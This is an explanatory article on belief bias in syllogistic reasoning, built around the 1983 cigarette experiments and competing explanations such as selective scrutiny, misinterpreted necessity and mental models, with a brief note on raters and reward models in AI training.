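# Belief bias: how the believability of a conclusion affects judgments of the argument for it

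## Valid arguments, believable conclusions and the task that separates them

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject one because its conclusion is unbelievable, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Psychologists have studied it since the 1920s, mostly by giving people short logical arguments and asking which ones are valid. It resembles motivated reasoning, in which people defend opinions they care about, but Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that the beliefs behind belief bias need not matter to the person who holds them. For example, people will accept a bad argument that all roses are flowers, though hardly anyone has a stake in whether they are.

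Judging arguments is also part of how companies build AI systems. A rater is a person who scores or compares model outputs, often to produce training data. Developers train a reward model to predict raters' judgments and use its scores to train another model. A model judge is a language model used in place of a human rater.

### Validity and truth

Most experiments on belief bias use syllogisms. A syllogism is an argument with two premises (the statements it starts from) and a conclusion, which together relate three categories. Each statement takes the form "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, call these forms moods. "Some" here means "at least one", so "Some A are B" is still true if all A are B.

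A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A conclusion is believable if people rate it as true from general knowledge, before they see any argument for it. Believability depends on the conclusion alone, whereas validity depends on how the conclusion relates to the premises, so a valid argument can have an unbelievable conclusion and an invalid argument can have a believable one.

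The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* gives an example of an invalid argument whose statements are all true: all psychological scientists do empirical research, William James did empirical research, so William James was a psychological scientist. If Marie Curie replaces James, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false, so the premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

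A valid argument can also have a false conclusion, but only if at least one premise is false. An argument for a false conclusion is therefore never sound, which is one reason people might sensibly count an absurd conclusion against an argument in everyday life. Experimenters remove this reason by telling participants to assume the premises are true.

### Four arguments about cigarettes

The design that most later researchers adopted comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They crossed validity with believability, which gives four kinds of problem. Here are the four on the subject of cigarettes, with each pair of premises joined into one sentence:

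| Kind of problem | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
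| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |

Both valid problems have the form "No A are B; some C are B; therefore some C are not A". Nothing that is B can be an A, so the Cs that are B are not As. The conclusion follows whatever the letters stand for.

The invalid problems have premises of the same form but reverse the conclusion to "some A are not C". One counterexample is enough to show that this conclusion doesn't follow. For the believable version, a counterexample is a world in which every addictive thing is a cigarette, all the addictive cigarettes are expensive, and some other cigarettes are inexpensive and not addictive. Both premises are true in that world, since no addictive thing is inexpensive and some cigarettes are. But the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is false.

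Most readers will feel some resistance to this. Plenty of addictive things are not cigarettes, and everybody knows it. But that knowledge comes from outside the argument, and the premises would be just as true in a world where cigarettes were the only addictive thing there was. (For the unbelievable version the counterexample takes less imagination: every cigarette is addictive and expensive, and some other addictive thing, coffee perhaps, is cheap.)

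Each conclusion in the table appears twice, word for word, once after premises that establish it and once after premises that don't. If people accept it more often in the valid case, the wording can't be the reason. Each pair of premises also appears twice, once with a believable conclusion and once with an unbelievable one. Logic and belief lead to the same answer on two of the problems, the valid believable one and the invalid unbelievable one. The other two are conflict problems, where a person who judges by belief will get the logic wrong.

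Evans and colleagues had 32 people who took no part in the experiment rate the conclusions from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" averaged 6.25 and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" averaged 2.81. The researchers also built matching pairs about police dogs, vitamin tablets and millionaires. The ratings differed least for the vitamin pair, at 5.75 and 3.81. The "unbelievable" conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, averaging about a point below the middle of the scale, while the believable ones were rated near the top.

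Each participant in the first experiment solved four problems, one of each kind and each on a different topic. The experimenters embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles. They told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" if the conclusion "necessarily follows from the statements in the passage" and "no" otherwise. For the third experiment, they tightened the wording to "if, and only if" and repeated that sentence at the end of the instructions, to address the objection that participants had misunderstood the task. The instructions make "no" the right answer to both invalid problems, whether or not the conclusion is believable, but participants in the first experiment said "yes" to the believable one 92 per cent of the time.

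### From Wilkins to Revlin

*Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence* (Wallace, 1970) traces the English-language work back to Wilkins, who gave college students a four-part syllogism test in 1928. The parts were meant to share the same logical forms and differ only in wording: familiar words, letters, invented or obscure words, and what Wilkins called "suggestive" material, where the truth of the conclusion mostly clashed with the validity of the argument. Students did best with the familiar words. *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time* (Parrott, 1967) reproduces one suggestive item, with the premises that all Anglosaxons are English and all British are Anglosaxons. It follows that all British are English, and students had to judge that conclusion valid even if they knew it was false because Scots are British but not English.

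Parrott objected that Wilkins alone had decided which items in this study were suggestive, and that its familiar and suggestive parts did not match exactly in logical structure, so some of the difference between them may not have been due to belief.

Janis and Frick (1943), in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*, dealt with the first problem by having nineteen people judge a set of syllogisms and then mark whether they agreed with each conclusion. Participants made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and the reverse when they disagreed. Belief bias predicts this pattern, but the sample was very small, and because the same people made both judgments in one sitting, the first may have influenced the second.

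Other researchers in the 1940s studied something slightly different, the effect of emotion. Lefford reported in 1946 that students did far worse on emotionally charged syllogisms than on neutral ones. When Wallace re-examined Lefford's forty items, the truth of the conclusion seemed mostly to match the validity of the argument in the neutral half and mostly to conflict with it in the emotional half. Two American women who repeated the exercise without knowing its purpose tended to find the same pattern. Parrott had students rate the truth of the premises and found that these ratings also differed reliably between the two halves. The effect Lefford attributed to emotion may well have been belief bias.

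Mary Henle questioned whether any of this showed bad reasoning. In a 1962 paper, as Parrott summarises it, Henle attributed errors on syllogisms to people failing to accept the logical task, restating a premise, leaving one out, or adding one of their own. Someone who adds a premise may reason well, but from different premises than the ones given. Henle had some evidence for this from earlier work with Michael, in which students who received much fuller instructions in how to handle syllogisms became more accurate on both politically loaded and abstract items.

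In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) turned this line of thought into a model that could make predictions. In their model, people reason rationally and make errors only in interpreting the premises. They tested this with syllogisms for which the most common misreading of a premise would not change the right answer. Twenty-five students chose from five possible answers to each syllogism. On valid problems, they were right 83 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 66.6 per cent of the time when they conflicted. Revlin and colleagues considered this a modest effect. The 11 students who made no errors when logic and belief agreed still got 88.7 per cent right when the two conflicted.

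Evans and colleagues thought Revlin and colleagues' test of belief bias was too weak, and one of their objections is hard to answer. One problem meant to set logic against belief had the premises that no U.S. governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheiks do. The valid answer was "Some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors". Revlin and colleagues counted "No Arabian sheiks are U.S. governors" as the believable answer, but the valid answer is just as true, so students could choose it without overriding any belief. Presenting one conclusion at a time and asking whether it follows avoids this difficulty.

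### Conversion, atmosphere and figure

Three other influences on how people judge syllogisms can pass for belief bias, or hide it.

The misreading that Revlin and colleagues had in mind is conversion, the common mistake of taking "All A are B" to mean "All B are A" as well. Wallace reports that 26 per cent of Wilkins's students accepted that if all good students get high marks on intelligence tests, then everyone with high marks is a good student. Wallace also listed eighteen plausible forms of three textbook fallacies and found that sixteen would look valid to someone who makes this mistake.

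General knowledge governs when people convert a premise, which complicates research on belief. Hardly anyone who reads "All horses are animals" goes on to think that all animals are horses, but with less familiar categories people may lack the knowledge that would stop them. Revlin and colleagues give the example of an old test item: all Russians are Bolsheviks, some Bolsheviks are undemocratic, so some undemocratic people are Russian. The argument is invalid. If a student accepts it, researchers can't tell from the answer whether the student agreed with the conclusion out of prejudice or read the first premise as including "all Bolsheviks are Russians", in which case the conclusion does follow.

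The cigarette problems avoid this because they contain no "all" premises. "No A are B" means the same as "No B are A", and "Some A are B" means the same as "Some B are A", so people can convert these premises without error. If they still accept the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, conversion is not the explanation.

Atmosphere is a preference for conclusions whose wording matches that of the premises. Woodworth and Sells proposed in 1935 that a negative premise inclines people towards a negative conclusion, and a "some" premise towards a "some" conclusion. Wallace reproduces figures that Sells collected from 65 people. Given a "no" premise followed by a "some" premise, they accepted invalid conclusions of the form "some are not" 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for "no", 22 per cent for "some are" and 8 per cent for "all".

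Wallace doubted that the atmosphere effect was a bias against logic. A valid syllogism with a negative premise does need a negative conclusion, and one with a "some" premise needs a "some" conclusion, so a person who follows these two rules has part of the logic right, though not all of it. In Sells's own data, the more intelligent group made far fewer errors overall but showed the effect more strongly. Wallace's point seems fair, but atmosphere can distort an experiment however one describes it. In the valid problems of Revlin and colleagues, atmosphere favoured the correct answer, so students could score well without much reasoning. The four cigarette conclusions, by contrast, all have the form "some are not", so atmosphere favours them equally.

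Figure is the arrangement of terms in the premises, which depends on where the shared category appears in each. Johnson-Laird and Steedman showed in 1978 that figure affects which conclusions people draw, valid or not. The first experiment by Evans and colleagues had a weakness here. With premises in the order A–B, C–B, the valid conclusions always ran from C to A and the invalid ones from A to C. If people prefer conclusions that run from C to A, they will appear more logical than they are.

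In the second experiment the researchers therefore swapped the quantifiers of the premises. "Some A are B; no C are B; therefore some A are not C" is valid, and its conclusion puts A before C instead of after it, so they could use both orders in valid and invalid problems. The order did not significantly affect what people accepted.

Later work suggests why figure mattered so little here. *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports four experiments, which found belief bias but no figural bias when people judged a supplied conclusion, and the reverse when they had to produce their own. People who are given a conclusion can start from it and work back to the premises, or judge it without considering the premises at all.

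## What the 1983 experiments found

In the first experiment, participants accepted arguments with believable conclusions equally often whether they were valid or not. Validity made a difference only when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues tested 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic in that experiment, then 64 more, then another 32, and changed the problems each time to remove some other explanation of the result. These are the percentages who said that the conclusion followed:

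| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A row would read 100, 100, 0, 0 if people judged purely by logic, and 100, 0, 100, 0 if they judged purely by belief. The first experiment's row is much closer to the belief pattern, and the other two are somewhere in between.

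### Belief, logic and the interaction

In the second and largest experiment, participants accepted an average of 74 per cent of valid arguments (86 per cent when the conclusion was believable and 62 per cent when it was unbelievable) and 39.5 per cent of invalid ones (66 and 13 per cent respectively). The effect of logic is the difference, 34.5 points. Participants accepted 76 per cent of believable conclusions and 37.5 per cent of unbelievable ones, so the effect of belief is 38.5 points.

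Validity affected acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Participants accepted 86% of valid arguments and 66% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, a gap of 20 points. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 62% and 13%, a gap of 49 points. Psychologists call this pattern the belief-by-logic interaction, and its size here is 29 points (49 minus 20). Equivalently, believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments (53 points) more than valid ones (24 points), which gives the same 29-point difference.

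In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, the effect of belief was 65 percentage points and the effect of logic only 19. Participants got 27 per cent of the conflict problems right in that experiment, 48 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the third, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Revlin and colleagues' students had got two thirds of the conflict problems right.

The 92 per cent for invalid believable arguments was probably a little high by chance, though. One group of 16 in the second experiment did almost the same task as the first 24 people, and only 63 per cent of that group accepted these arguments. Later papers usually cite 71 per cent, the pooled figure from all three experiments.

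The effects of belief and logic were statistically significant in all three experiments. The interaction was significant in the first two but just missed in the third (p = .067). If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this strong in the predicted direction about one time in fifteen, and the usual cut-off is one in twenty. The interaction in the third experiment was still 23 points, and Evans and colleagues suggested that stricter instructions might have weakened it. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, later gave the same materials to 80 students. Acceptance rates, in the order of the table, were 74, 59, 70 and 29 per cent, and the interaction was clear (p < .001). The pattern in the acceptance rates is therefore well supported, although psychologists dispute what it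 measures. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, recounts an objection that Dube and colleagues raised to the whole method in 2010.

### What each experiment ruled out

The first experiment ruled out conversion and atmosphere: its problems controlled for both, and the bias was enormous all the same.

But the bias might have come from how the problems were presented. A newspaper-style passage could distract people from the two premises, and having to justify each answer aloud could change the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore divided participants into four groups of 16. One group saw only the premises and explained their answers afterwards. The other three groups read the full passages. One of them explained their answers afterwards, one thought aloud while working, and one worked in silence.

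The groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. People who saw only the premises accepted the invalid believable argument 44 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 75 per cent in the other groups, so the passages may have made judgments somewhat worse, with the groups too small for the effect to be detected. Even without the passages, participants accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 18 points on valid problems and 38 points on invalid ones, so the passages did not create the bias.

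The main change in the third experiment addressed a doubt about whether participants had used logic in the earlier ones. The earlier valid problems all had the premise "some C are B" and the conclusion "some C are not A", so "some" applied to the same category in both, whereas it never did in the invalid problems. Participants could therefore have accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones just by looking for this match, without reasoning.

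The researchers removed the clue by reversing the premises. "No B are A; some B are C; therefore some C are not A" is valid for the same reason as before, but "some" now applies to B in the premise, and B does not appear in the conclusion. Each participant solved four problems in the old arrangement and four in the new one. Participants accepted valid arguments equally often in both, 91 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 53 per cent when it was unbelievable. Acceptance rates for invalid arguments differed by only a few percentage points between the two arrangements. So people seem to have some ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, even if they often fail to use it.

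The third experiment also had the stricter instructions, and the effect of belief was still nearly 50 points. Evans and colleagues concluded that if participants were failing to accept the logical task, as Henle had suggested, it was because they could not. This seems slightly too strong. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports three experiments on fuller instructions, with mixed results, and concludes overall that elaborated instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. At least some of the bias must therefore depend on how people understand the task.

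### What participants said

Evans and colleagues recorded what people said about each problem. They scored the transcripts, or protocols, on whether the person mentioned both premises and whether the person brought in anything irrelevant to the logic, from the passage or from outside it.

The most informative problem was the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, because participants divided fairly evenly on it. Across the three experiments, 68 per cent of the people who accepted it mentioned both premises, compared with 19 per cent of those who rejected it. Irrelevant remarks came from 63 per cent of the people who rejected the argument and 26 per cent of those who accepted it.

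For the 48 people who thought aloud while working, the researchers also noted the order in which they mentioned things. In about 40 per cent of cases people talked about the conclusion and never mentioned a premise. In a little over a quarter they began with the conclusion and then turned to the premises, and in about another quarter they went from the premises to the conclusion. The paper gives the percentage of answers in each group that agreed with belief. Converted into acceptance rates, the figures are:

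| What the person mentioned | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 86 | 30 | 73 | 2 |
| Conclusion, then premises | 100 | 52 | 78 | 3 |
| Premises, then conclusion | 88 | 70 | 54 | 19 |

People who mentioned only the conclusion accepted believable conclusions about 64 points more often than unbelievable ones. For people who started from the premises the difference was about 27 points. That is much smaller, but still large for people who were apparently doing what the experimenters had asked. They accepted 54 per cent of invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion and 19 per cent when they didn't. (Some of these numbers are fragile. Only about eight people started from the premises on the invalid unbelievable problem, so 19 per cent means one or two of them.)

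Barston (1986), in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, distinguished forward, backward and conclusion-based reasoning, with belief bias increasing in that order. A person reasoning forward works from the premises to a conclusion, while a person reasoning backward starts with the conclusion and checks it against the premises.

If the direction of reasoning matters, belief bias should shrink when people are given no conclusion to start from. Barston found no belief bias in two experiments in which people constructed their own conclusions. The experiments in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* also fit this prediction, since belief affected only the people who judged a supplied conclusion.

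In *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, Markovits and Nantel (1989) did find belief bias when people produced their own conclusions. They gave 186 French-speaking university students eight syllogisms each. Some students judged conclusions and others wrote their own. Each task had one version with conclusions that students had beliefs about and another with neutral ones. The researchers counted how many of the eight answers went in the direction belief would favor. Students who judged conclusions averaged 2.36 such answers with neutral content and 3.05 with content they had beliefs about. Those who wrote their own averaged 2.39 and 3.89. Belief mattered at least as much when students wrote their own conclusions. Barston suspected that this kind of task needs more salient beliefs to produce the effect. That could explain why the results differ, although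 the 1983 materials alone could not have shown it.

### Reasoning or rationalisation

All this assumes that people's words reflect how they reached their answers. Evans had reason to doubt that, because in 1975 he and Wason had argued that people on a different reasoning task were giving logical-sounding justifications for choices already determined by a non-logical bias. A participant who immediately rejects "some cigarettes are not addictive", and then has to say something, may talk about nicotine just because it comes to mind.

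Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud while they work tend to report the information they are attending to, whereas people who explain themselves afterwards may be reconstructing it. In the second experiment, the transcripts were much the same with either method, so the evidence does not depend on after-the-fact explanations.

The best evidence that the transcripts reflect real reasoning comes from six people in the second experiment who accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. All six mentioned both premises, and none mentioned anything irrelevant. They can't have been justifying a decision based on belief, since they would then have rejected the argument. They seem to have tried to work the problem out and got it wrong.

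The protocols also show signs of rationalisation. People who mentioned only the conclusion still accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 13 percentage points when they believed the conclusion and 28 when they didn't, so the premises must have influenced them too. Among people who accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, 60 per cent brought in irrelevant information, compared with 43 per cent of those who rejected it, as though to justify a conclusion the premises didn't support. Evans and colleagues concluded that the protocols reflect partly reasoning and partly rationalisation, which seems right.

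In the third experiment, a person's answer to one problem barely predicted their answer to another, so the results do not support dividing people into those who are logical and those who go by belief. Everyone judged two kinds of valid problem with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted the first kind, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

A reviewer objected that valid arguments for false conclusions have false premises, so participants might have been put off by an odd premise, such as "no addictive things are inexpensive", rather than by the conclusion. Evans and colleagues used the protocols to reply that most people concentrated on the conclusion in these problems, and that 70 per cent of those who started from the premises accepted the argument. This shows that odd premises were not the main cause. But the same people accepted 88 per cent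 of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, and the premises could account for some of that 18-point gap.

Lambell and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether concentrating on the conclusion causes belief bias, since a correlation between what people say and how they answer can't show that one causes the other. They showed half of their 80 students the conclusion before the premises and the other half the premises first. Some students in each half also had a three-second delay between the two parts. If concentrating on the conclusion causes the bias, it should have been larger when the conclusion came first. But the effect of belief was 25 points with the conclusion first and 31 points with the premises first, and the difference was not significant. The effect of logic did change, and fell from 23 points to 11. The delay made no difference to either effect.

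Lambell and colleagues suggested that belief bias might already have been as strong as it could get, but this is hard to accept because the effect of belief was more than twice as large in the first 1983 experiment than in theirs. A simpler possibility is that the causation runs partly the other way, and people who are struggling with the premises, or have given up on them, talk about the conclusion because it is the only part they have an opinion on. Lambell and colleagues' experiment also controlled only which sentence students saw first, and once everything was on the screen, they could start anywhere.

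### Accepting the believable or rejecting the unbelievable

The 1983 results don't show whether believable conclusions lead people to accept invalid arguments, unbelievable conclusions lead them to reject valid ones, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires neutral conclusions, about which people have no particular opinion, and Evans and colleagues didn't include any.

Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning*, included them. Sixty psychology undergraduates judged arguments for believable conclusions such as "some animals are not cats", for conclusions that were false by definition, such as "some kings are not men", and for neutral ones such as "some artists are not beekeepers". The percentages who accepted them were:

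| | Believable | Neutral | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 72 | 80 | 63 |
| Invalid | 65 | 58 | 32 |

Overall, students accepted 68 per cent of believable conclusions, 69 per cent of neutral ones and 48 per cent of unbelievable ones. This suggests that belief bias is mostly a reluctance to accept unbelievable conclusions.

These baselines also suggest that belief caused only some of the errors in the 1983 experiments. There, 71 per cent of people accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, but 58 per cent of Quayle and Ball's students accepted an equally bad argument with a neutral conclusion about artists and beekeepers. Most people who accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion might well have accepted it anyway, because the argument is hard. The 10 per cent acceptance rate for the invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion is more unusual. Many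 of the people who rejected that argument probably did so because they disbelieved the conclusion, not because they saw that the argument was invalid.

Several other studies are consistent with Quayle and Ball, who describe two 1990 experiments by Evans and Pollard. People in these experiments rated conclusions from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and only the unbelievable conclusions differed significantly from the neutral ones. Lambell and colleagues report the same pattern from Newstead and colleagues' 1992 work and from *Debiasing by instruction*.

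The results of Markovits and Nantel point the other way. Their neutral conclusions used invented words, so that "roses are flowers" became "pennes are flowers". Students accepted 43 per cent of neutral conclusions and 62 per cent of believable ones with one invalid form of argument, and 30 and 47 per cent with another. When the argument was valid, an unbelievable conclusion hardly reduced acceptance. In one valid form, students accepted 87 per cent of unbelievable conclusions and 90 per cent of neutral ones. In the other, they accepted slightly more unbelievable conclusions than neutral ones.

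Part of the disagreement comes from the design of Markovits and Nantel's study. They used only conflict problems, so they had no invalid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, the kind for which Quayle and Ball found the largest drop. One of their valid forms (if all mammals walk and whales are mammals, then whales walk) was also so easy that belief was unlikely to affect the answers. Their students accepted fewer invalid neutral conclusions, so belief could raise acceptance by a larger amount.

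Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, tested a wider range of syllogisms, including some whose conclusions people rarely accept. They also asked some participants whether a conclusion was possible given the premises, instead of whether it had to be true. People rejected unbelievable conclusions markedly more often than neutral or abstract controls, on every kind of syllogism and under both instructions. They also accepted believable conclusions significantly more often than the controls. Belief therefore seems to work in both directions, but its effect on unbelievable conclusions is more dependable, and experiments with only a few hard problems can easily miss the increased acceptance of believable ones.

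## Why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable

People in the 1983 experiments were much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusion. Psychologists have several explanations, most of which concern what a person does after reading a conclusion that seems true or false.

The cigarette problems are useful for comparing these explanations because both conflict problems have the same premises: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" follows from them but is hard to believe, while "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is easy to believe but doesn't follow. In all three experiments, people accepted believable invalid conclusions more often than unbelievable valid ones.

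Guyote and Sternberg suggested in 1981 that people store and manipulate factual information more easily than other information. Evans and colleagues pointed out that people should then reason more logically about believable conclusions, when in fact they had reasoned more logically about unbelievable ones.

Later experiments make it unlikely that the interaction came mainly from the materials. The original unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, so belief may have increased acceptance of invalid arguments more than disbelief increased rejection of valid ones. In *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Ball and Quayle (1999) had 30 people rate possible conclusions from −3 to +3 and kept those with the most extreme and consistent ratings. Their unbelievable conclusions were false by definition, and the interaction was still significant.

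### Selective scrutiny

According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept a conclusion they already believe without checking the argument, and check whether it follows from the premises only when they don't believe it. Evans and colleagues compared this to a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that people accept research uncritically when it agrees with their views but criticise its methods when it doesn't.

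A person who works this way would accept "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" without consulting the premises. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" seems false, so the person would go back to the premises, see that the inexpensive cigarettes can't be addictive, and accept this conclusion too. Errors come from accepting believable conclusions without checking them and from making mistakes when checking unbelievable ones.

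This account fits the first 1983 experiment, in which people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. It fits the other two less well, because people accepted valid believable arguments 20 to 24 percentage points more often than invalid believable ones, so some of them must have checked conclusions they already believed. The account also does not fit the results for unbelievable conclusions well. Mistakes in checking should go in both directions, but people wrongly rejected nearly half of the valid arguments and wrongly accepted hardly any of the invalid ones. Disbelief must therefore have influenced the answer itself, in addition to any effect it had on whether people checked.

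Evans and colleagues could test the account further with the recordings of people thinking aloud. If disbelief sends people back to the premises, fewer people should mention the conclusion alone when it is unbelievable. That proportion fell only from 43 to 38 per cent, while the proportion who started with the conclusion and went on to the premises rose only from 27 to 31 per cent. These shifts are far too small to produce the interaction.

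Among people who started from the premises, belief also misled more of them on the invalid believable problem than on the valid unbelievable one. Selective scrutiny was supposed to explain this pattern, but these people had looked at the premises in both cases, so a failure to look can't explain the difference.

If belief acts before reasoning starts, as selective scrutiny holds, harder logic should cause more random mistakes but shouldn't make people rely more on belief. Evans and Pollard reported this result in 1990, although later researchers questioned their analysis. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, tested the prediction again with 48 students, varying difficulty by changing the order of the terms. In the easier problems, the category shared by both premises came at the end of the first and the start of the second. In the harder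 ones, it came at the start of the first and the end of the second, so people had to rearrange the premises. The effect of belief was 20 points on the easier problems and 32 on the harder ones, which counts against selective scrutiny. But under nearly every theory, the effect of logic should have shrunk on the harder problems, and it didn't, so changing the order may have done more than make the problems harder.

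### Misinterpreted necessity

Evans and colleagues' other main explanation, the misinterpreted necessity account, is that people consider the premises first. They accept conclusions that the premises guarantee and reject those that the premises rule out. They rely on belief only when the premises leave the conclusion open. The right answer in that case is "no", because a conclusion that might be false doesn't necessarily follow, but people may not understand "necessarily" in this strict sense. Evans and colleagues cited work by Dickstein from 1980 and 1981 as evidence that people do have trouble with it.

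The two cigarette premises leave open whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, so a person who believes that conclusion will say "yes" to it. The premises guarantee that some cigarettes are not addictive, so the person will say "yes" to that as well, whatever they believe about cigarettes. Selective scrutiny predicts the same answers. The two accounts agree on all four kinds of problem in the 1983 design, because every invalid conclusion in that design is one that the premises leave open.

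Brand, Riesterer and Ragni (2021), in *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning*, show that ordinary belief-bias data do little to separate selective scrutiny from misinterpreted necessity. They turned each account into a series of yes-or-no steps and used it to predict the individual answers of 993 people from 22 studies. When the reasoning steps followed standard logic, selective scrutiny predicted 67 per cent of answers correctly and misinterpreted necessity 68 per cent. Logic with no role for belief predicted 63 per cent.

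The accounts disagree about believable conclusions that the premises rule out. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and all cigarettes are inexpensive, then no cigarettes are addictive. According to the selective scrutiny account, people will still accept the conclusion that some cigarettes are addictive, because they believe it and won't check the argument, whereas the misinterpreted necessity account predicts that they will reject it.

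Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) used this difference to test the accounts in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The interaction disappeared in two experiments that included only determinate problems, in which the premises settle whether the conclusion is true. This is a serious problem for selective scrutiny, because people who accept believable conclusions without checking can't know whether the premises leave those conclusions open or rule them out.

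If people misunderstand "necessarily", explaining the word properly should reduce belief bias. Newstead and colleagues reported an experiment in which the bias disappeared under instructions that stressed logical necessity. But in the first experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, it persisted under instructions of this kind. The second experiment used Newstead and colleagues' exact instructions and their neutral conclusions, and believability again had significant effects.

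Evans, Handley and Harper found that belief also affects judgments of whether a conclusion is merely possible, which is even harder to reconcile with the account. Those judgments don't require an understanding of necessity, so misunderstanding it can't explain the effect. The account also doesn't explain why anyone would reject a valid argument, as nearly half of the people in the 1983 study did when the conclusion was unbelievable. Misunderstanding necessity may add to belief bias, but it can't be the whole explanation.

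### Mental models

A more detailed account comes from Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason with mental models, which are simplified representations of situations in which the premises are true. *Not All Syllogisms Are Created Equal* (Solcz, 2011) describes three stages in which people build a model of the premises, draw a conclusion from it, and then search for other models of the premises in which that conclusion is false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model.

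Oakhill and Johnson-Laird proposed in 1985 that belief affects the search for counterexamples. When a conclusion is true in their first mental model of the premises, people accept it if they believe it and keep looking for a counterexample if they don't.

The two cigarette premises allow three models, if we ignore how many things of each kind there are:

| Model | What it contains | "Some cigarettes are not addictive" | "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" |
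|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inexpensive, non-addictive cigarettes; expensive addictive things that are not cigarettes | True | True |
| 2 | Everything in model 1, plus expensive addictive cigarettes | True | True |
| 3 | Inexpensive, non-addictive cigarettes; expensive addictive cigarettes | True | False |

Both conclusions are true in the first model. A person who believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes stops there and accepts the invalid argument, although its conclusion is false in model 3. A person who doubts that some cigarettes are not addictive checks the other models, finds that the inexpensive cigarettes are non-addictive in all of them, and accepts the valid argument. The predicted answer is again "yes" to both arguments, and the typical error is stopping too soon.

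This account also explains why the interaction disappeared in Newstead and colleagues' first two experiments. If the premises rule out a conclusion, it is false even in the first model, so people can reject it before belief influences the search. They then ran a third experiment to compare mental models with misinterpreted necessity, and two follow-ups. All three supported mental models. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people try to model the premises but don't build alternative models if a believable conclusion is consistent with the first one.

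Under this theory, belief shouldn't affect judgments of syllogisms that have only one model, because there are no other models to search for. But Ball and Quayle describe work by Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham in 1989 that found such an effect. To explain it, supporters of the theory had to add a separate filter for conclusions, which Ball and Quayle call ad hoc. The filter also helps explain why so many people reject valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, which the theory can't easily explain without it. But if people can reject a conclusion simply because it is unbelievable, the search for counterexamples explains only part of belief bias.

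In *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Quayle and Ball (2000) kept the models but changed the role of belief. In their account, people try to reason about every conclusion and fall back on belief when the problem overloads working memory, the limited store for holding and manipulating information. Valid arguments are less demanding because the conclusion stays true as people add models, so one model can be enough to make them confident. To reject the invalid cigarette argument, a person has to reach model 3. Someone who loses track before then will be unsure and will accept the conclusion because it is believable.

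This explanation is close to misinterpreted necessity, except that the uncertainty comes from limited memory rather than a misunderstood word. The confidence ratings that Quayle and Ball collected in 1997 give it some support. People were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

### Selective processing

All the accounts so far have difficulty explaining why people reject valid arguments. Selective processing theory, which Evans developed in 2000 and then with Handley and Harper, explains this by proposing that belief affects reasoning twice.

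People's default is to accept a believable conclusion and reject an unbelievable one. Some give that answer without further thought. Those who reason about the problem build only one model. They look for one in which the conclusion is true if it is believable, or false if it is unbelievable.

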